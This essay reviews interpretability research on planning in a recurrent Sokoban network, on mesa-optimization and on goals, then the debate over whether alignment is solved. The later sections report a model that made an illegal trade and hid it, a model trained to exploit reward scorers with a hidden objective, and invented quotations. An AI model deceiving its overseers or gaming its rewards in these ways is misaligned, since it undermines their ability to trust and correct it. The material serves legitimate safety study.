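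A probe can predict well and still be a poor tool for changing behaviour, because it is trained only to predict accurately. Suppose one channel controls a move and three others tend to be active at the same time. The probe may put weight on all four because together they give a steadier reading. An edit along the probe's direction then partly changes channels that have no influence on the move. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the earlier probes had this problem, with weight on both the path channels and channels that were only correlated with them.

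### Larger boards and other training runs

An explanation of a mechanism should help predict when the mechanism will fail, and perhaps how to repair it. The network solves some boards larger than those it trained on but fails on others that look simple. In one level, the path to the targets zigzags through a row of alleys, and the network solves versions up to 15×15 but none of the larger ones. It solves the dead-end level at 20×20 but not at 30×30.

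The cause can be seen in the path channels, where a route's activations fade as the route gets longer. On a 40×40 board, the plan dies out after 10 to 15 squares, and training had never required a plan to reach much further. If that is the problem, stronger weights should help, so Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that carry the hidden state between layers and passes by 1.2. The network then solved the zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the dead-end level up to 40×40. With a factor of 1.4, however, the plan on the 40×40 board got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere changed chaotically.

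This is some of the best evidence for the account, because the repair follows from it. However, strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well than strengthening all the recurrent kernels, so the remaining channels may contribute more to long plans than the account implies.

To check whether the mechanism was an accident of one training run, the researchers examined four more networks of the same type, each trained from a different random start, and labelled their channels with an automatic procedure. On the original network, the automatic labels matched the hand labels only moderately well, with an F1 score of 73.7% for the box and agent channels. But the procedure identified both short-term and long-term path channels in all four new networks, and the weights between them had the same forward and backward extension pattern. Most of the networks also had the pattern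 of competition between directions. Comparing channels and weights is a weaker test than repeating the ablations would be.

The competition appears early in training. To date it, the researchers compared *s*, the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves, with *x*, the average weight between different directions:

W = (s − x) / (|s| + |x|).

W equals +1 whenever *s* is positive and *x* is negative, which means that each direction reinforces itself and suppresses the others. W began near −1 and reached +1 by 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the full run. Because W depends only on the signs, it can reach +1 before the mechanism reaches full strength, and the weights did continue to grow. Still, the timing fits the early appearance of the benefit from extra thinking time.

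### Unexplained behaviour

Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed one type of network that plays one game, and other networks may plan differently. In 2024, they had trained a probe on a non-recurrent network and could read future box moves from it almost as well as from the recurrent one, with an F1 score of 84.5%. The non-recurrent network built its plan from layer to layer and had no way to improve it over several steps. It is unknown whether this network uses anything like extension kernels.

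In the Sokoban network, 21 channels are still unlabeled, and some of them seem to matter on harder levels. The researchers are confident that the unlabeled ones affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term path channels predict the next move almost perfectly. This argument is weak on its own, because the researchers also found probes that predict without being causal.

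The account also doesn't fully explain which routes the network considers. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can switch the network to a different plan for no good reason. The network can also waste moves by switching plans partway. In a 2024 test with two equally good paths, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent take three steps along one, return to the start and take the other.

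The most important gap in this explanation is how the network chooses the order in which it moves the boxes. Short-term and long-term channels can keep two pushes at the same square in the right order, but that isn't enough to order the pushes in a whole level. The network sometimes carries out part of its plan for one box, works on a second, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a mechanism that finds a route for each box separately, but they have not worked out how or when the network switches between boxes.

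## Is the network a mesa-optimizer, and what is its goal?

When FAR.AI released the network in July 2024, the team called it a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model that searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally. Their evidence did not yet support that claim. In the accompanying paper, they argued that the network had a plan, and in a later revision Taufeeque and colleagues listed "lack of explicit search" among their findings, though with low confidence. By 2026 they were much more confident that the network was a mesa-optimizer, and wrote in their paper on path channels that their work answers "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

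The word "agentic" distinguishes the network from an earlier candidate mesa-optimizer. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (2023) that transformers can solve small regression problems internally while they process a prompt, which would mean they optimize the regression error. Taufeeque and colleagues reply that this isn't agentic behaviour. The Sokoban network acts in an environment, and its moves affect the positions it faces later.

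The same researchers have also been more tentative. In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but say they can identify only "sort of a value function". The title of the 2025 version mentioned a transition model and a value function, while the title of their ICLR paper mentions neither. Their hesitation over the value function matters because a system must be able to evaluate its options to search for good ones.

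### The four parts of a search

Taufeeque and colleagues list four things a search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic for choosing which options to explore, and a value function for choosing the final plan. In a chess program, the states are positions and the transition model is the rules of the game. The heuristic selects moves worth examining, and the value function scores the resulting positions. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the Sokoban network has a counterpart to each, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

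The transition model has the best support, because the researchers can read part of it directly from the weights of the extension kernels.

The network's representation of states is less like a conventional program's. A chess program can store the whole board as it would be in ten moves. The Sokoban network handles each box separately, and each of its layers keeps its own version of the plan. Its path channels indicate where a box will go, but nobody has found a representation of the complete future board in them.

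The heuristic is only partly known. It includes the tendency of routes to continue straight and to grow towards nearby boxes and targets. In the 2025 version of the paper, the researchers also called the channels they couldn't label "heuristics". That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't explain what those channels do.

Taufeeque and colleagues point to the strength of the activations in the path channels as the network's value function. They compare these activations to a Q function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The network carries positive activation from targets and negative activation from obstacles along a route, so the activation that decides the competition at a box's square depends partly on targets and obstacles many squares away.

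For the revision of the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to find the value of each plan, but it failed. If the network spreads its evaluation over all the squares of a route, there may be no single number for the probe to find, which could explain the failure. They also found that the network did not benefit more from thinking time on levels where A\*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions. But A\* examines positions one at a time, while the network extends many routes at once, so this result is stronger evidence against a resemblance to A\* than against search in general.

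Hubinger and colleagues also require the system to represent its objective explicitly. The network has channels that mark the targets, but the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to exist only in the weights that start routes at those squares and strengthen those routes. Whether that counts as explicit depends on how strictly one reads the definition. A more direct test would be to write a false target into the target channels and see whether the network pushes a box there. Taufeeque and colleagues report intervention scores for the movement and next-action channels, but not for the target channels.

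### A preference for whatever connects first

If the path channels hold the network's values, researchers can compare those values with the training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points per step, so longer routes should have lower values, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations do not reflect the plan's length.

The size of the difference that a true Q function would show is easy to work out. Suppose a box is the last one left and needs *n* pushes to reach its target, with no extra walking. The network gets 1 point for placing the box and 10 for finishing the level, and training discounts later rewards by 3% per step. The value of the route is then

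G(n) = 11γⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), with γ = 0.97.

A route of 7 pushes is worth about 8.5 points and a route of 13 about 6.5. An agent that chose routes by their expected reward would clearly prefer the shorter one.

The Sokoban network also usually takes the shorter route, but for a different reason. It builds routes square by square, so a short route usually connects a box to its target before a long one does, and then suppresses the alternatives. In ordinary play, choosing the shortest route and choosing the first route to connect therefore give nearly the same result.

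To separate the two, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a 13-square route on the left and a 7-square route on the right. They wrote both routes into the network's starting hidden state but left the last squares blank, so they could control how much work remained on each.

| Squares left on the 13-square route | Squares left on the 7-square route | Route the network chose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
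| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

When each route had two squares left to fill in, both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with a higher activation and the network erased the shorter one. When the long route had one more square to fill in, the short one won. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network here values a valid plan that is close to completion, rather than a short plan.

The experiment is good evidence that the total length of a route has little direct influence on the network's choice. It does not show a general tendency to choose long routes. When the two routes were tied, the long one won because the weights that extend routes in a straight line happened to favour it, and a different layout might have favoured the short one. The experiment also used only one level, with a hidden state that the network might never reach by itself.

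Taufeeque and colleagues call the mismatch benign. Short routes normally connect first, so the network usually behaves as if it were choosing routes by length. When it picks a longer route, it takes some unnecessary steps but still puts the box on a target.

The case resembles CoinRun, where two goals also led to the same behaviour throughout training. But an agent that runs past the coin seems to be pursuing a different goal, while a network that takes the first route that connects might just be pursuing the original one imperfectly. A driver who takes the first adequate route that comes to mind may still want to get home quickly. Calling the network's preference a learned *value* assumes that whatever settles the competition between routes is the network's goal, when it could equally be a shortcut in the search.

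The network may have information about length that it doesn't use to choose a route. Like many agents trained by reinforcement learning, it has a second output, the critic, which predicts future reward and helps with training. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably works by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, this prediction would depend on the length of the network's plan.

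Attempts to change the network's plans also provide evidence about its goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited its plan for a box, the network generally did not follow edits that would obviously have left the box stuck. If they forced a poor plan on it and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. A system that aims to solve the level would behave this way. But the researchers also suggest a more mundane explanation for both results: they had edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the hidden state still contained information that contradicted the edit.

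### Objections

An early objection was that extra time might not help the network plan, but only let it extract more complicated features from the current position, as a deeper network without recurrence would. Later work mostly answers this by showing that the network uses the time to extend and correct its plan. Recurrence and depth also differ less than the objection assumes, because running the same layers repeatedly makes a network deeper, and FAR.AI's non-recurrent network also had a readable plan. Whether a network is planning depends on what it computes with the extra depth.

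A harder objection to answer is that competition between pieces of a route is not the same as evaluating plans. Taufeeque and colleagues' own definition of search allows partial plans, and a wall at the far end of a route can change the network's choice at the near end, which is a kind of evaluation. But this evaluation applies to routes for a single box. The reward of 10 points depends on getting all four boxes onto targets, which can require a worse route for one box so that another can get through. Nobody has shown that the network assigns a value to a complete plan for the level.

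In the earlier *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, Garriga-Alonso described his maze-solving network as "technically a learned optimizer" because it could connect any two points. But he thought it was of little use for studying more capable mesa-optimizers, since it could pursue only a narrow range of goals. The Sokoban network is a considerable improvement because it has to deal with several boxes, irreversible mistakes and competing routes, though it too has one fixed kind of goal in which only the locations vary.

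The researchers also knew the goal in advance. They had chosen the reward, they could see the targets on the board, and they labelled channels by comparing them with features they expected to matter, such as targets and future pushes. With an unfamiliar network they would have none of these advantages. The main thing they did not know in advance was that the network is indifferent to route length. The reward gave them no reason to expect this, and the network's ordinary behaviour would have led them to expect the opposite. The discovery is small, but it is the kind the project was meant to make possible.

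The project has not found or corrected a harmful goal. The researchers repaired failures on very large boards, but these were failures of competence. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that identifying a model's goal directly will let researchers monitor for goal misgeneralization and correct it, but the Sokoban network had no serious case on which to test this.

### Plans and goals in language models

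In 2023, Garriga-Alonso set language models aside because their goals seemed too hard to probe. Other researchers have since made some progress on this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku often represents a rhyming word internally before it starts a line of verse. When they suppressed that representation or inserted one for another word, the model wrote a different line to fit the change. This is a causally active plan in the same sense as the Sokoban network's.

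Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations, unlike theirs, hold only for the prompt the researchers examined. But their own approach requires a network small enough for people to inspect every channel by hand.

Researchers have also made progress on identifying models' goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models during training. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective using interpretability tools, the model's behaviour and its training data. This is close to the planted-reward experiments that Garriga-Alonso proposed in 2023. However, finding the objective does not show that the model searches for ways to achieve it. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents, which appear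 to reason, internally optimize a goal.

### Garriga-Alonso's change of mind

By the time the path-channel paper appeared at ICLR, Garriga-Alonso no longer thought mesa-optimizers were the most urgent problem. In his late 2025 post *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he describes the classic fear that training will produce an AI with values humans don't share, perhaps a mesa-optimizer with an arbitrary goal. He called the models he saw "really nice and somewhat naive", and wrote that more reinforcement learning had made them both more capable and better at doing what their developers intended.

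He cites an Apollo Research experiment in which a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal trade and hid it. He thinks the model had inferred that its managers wanted this. The rate of misbehaviour fell to nearly 0% when the system prompt strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when the prompt strongly encouraged it. He also cites Cundy and Gleave, who reduced a model's lies from 25% to 5% by using lie-detecting probes as a training signal. He argues that models could not yet hide scheming in their written reasoning, and that nobody had seen them planning there to take over the world.

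Garriga-Alonso's explanation is that models learn what is good and bad from the human text they first train on, and that later training can easily draw on this. This reverses the view in his statement for the Future of Life Institute that nobody knew how to point an AI to human values. His undated MATS page refers to "our ability to point to" the good in a model, using methods such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. He calls the alignment of current models "basically solved".

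He also expects developers to have more than one chance. According to the outlet Transformer, he argues that progress is smooth and new models are expensive, so no single model will gain a decisive advantage, and people can learn from failures. Transformer also reports that he quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* drew many objections. Several readers disputed that models were honest, and one described ChatGPT inventing quotations from a PDF it could not read, though others thought this was closer to confusion than to lying. Another reader argued that the absence of power-seeking proves little, because a chess program doesn't steer towards good endgames until it is strong enough to recognise them. Garriga-Alonso replies to this kind of argument that models had been trained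 on plenty of text about power-seeking and openly discussed other bad behaviour in their reasoning, so some sign of it should have appeared. This is a fair point about the models of that time, but it depends on their reasoning being both legible and honest. He later added a note to the post calling its footnote on insider trading "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post".

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees with Garriga-Alonso about the trend but not the conclusion. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025, as measured by automated audits in which one AI tries to make another misbehave. Simple changes to the training data were often enough to achieve this. But people could still read and understand what those models did, and Leike expects that many current methods will no longer work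 the same way once people can't. He calls aligning models beyond that point "an unsolved problem". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Hubinger, whose definition the Sokoban work was meant to test, told Transformer much the same.

Garriga-Alonso doesn't consider future models safe. On his MATS page, he writes that the strongest reasons to doubt that alignment is solved concern models heavily trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes. He is also concerned about models that keep learning after release, since tests before release can't catch everything that happens later. The Sokoban network is an extreme example of outcome-based training, because it learned from rewards alone and never saw human text. It shows that such training can produce internal planning, but not whether good values learned from human text would survive it.

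His new projects follow from these concerns. He wants to rehearse the training of future models on a small scale, for instance by rewarding a model in faulty programming environments and giving it some control over which examples it learns from. This would test whether such control stops the model from learning to cheat, or whether the model chooses the easiest rewards. If AI developers can reliably make friendly models, he expects the main danger to become conflict between groups of humans, each with its own AIs. So he also proposes tools to help rivals trust each other, such as ways for one model to read another's internal states and ways to verify what computation a data centre has run.

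Garriga-Alonso has proposed continuing the Sokoban work by judging new methods of training probes by whether they recover the path channels. This is a harder test than recovering a planted circuit, because the path channels arose in ordinary training. But the channels represent movements, so passing would show only that a method can find the parts of a plan, and its ability to find a goal would still need to be tested.
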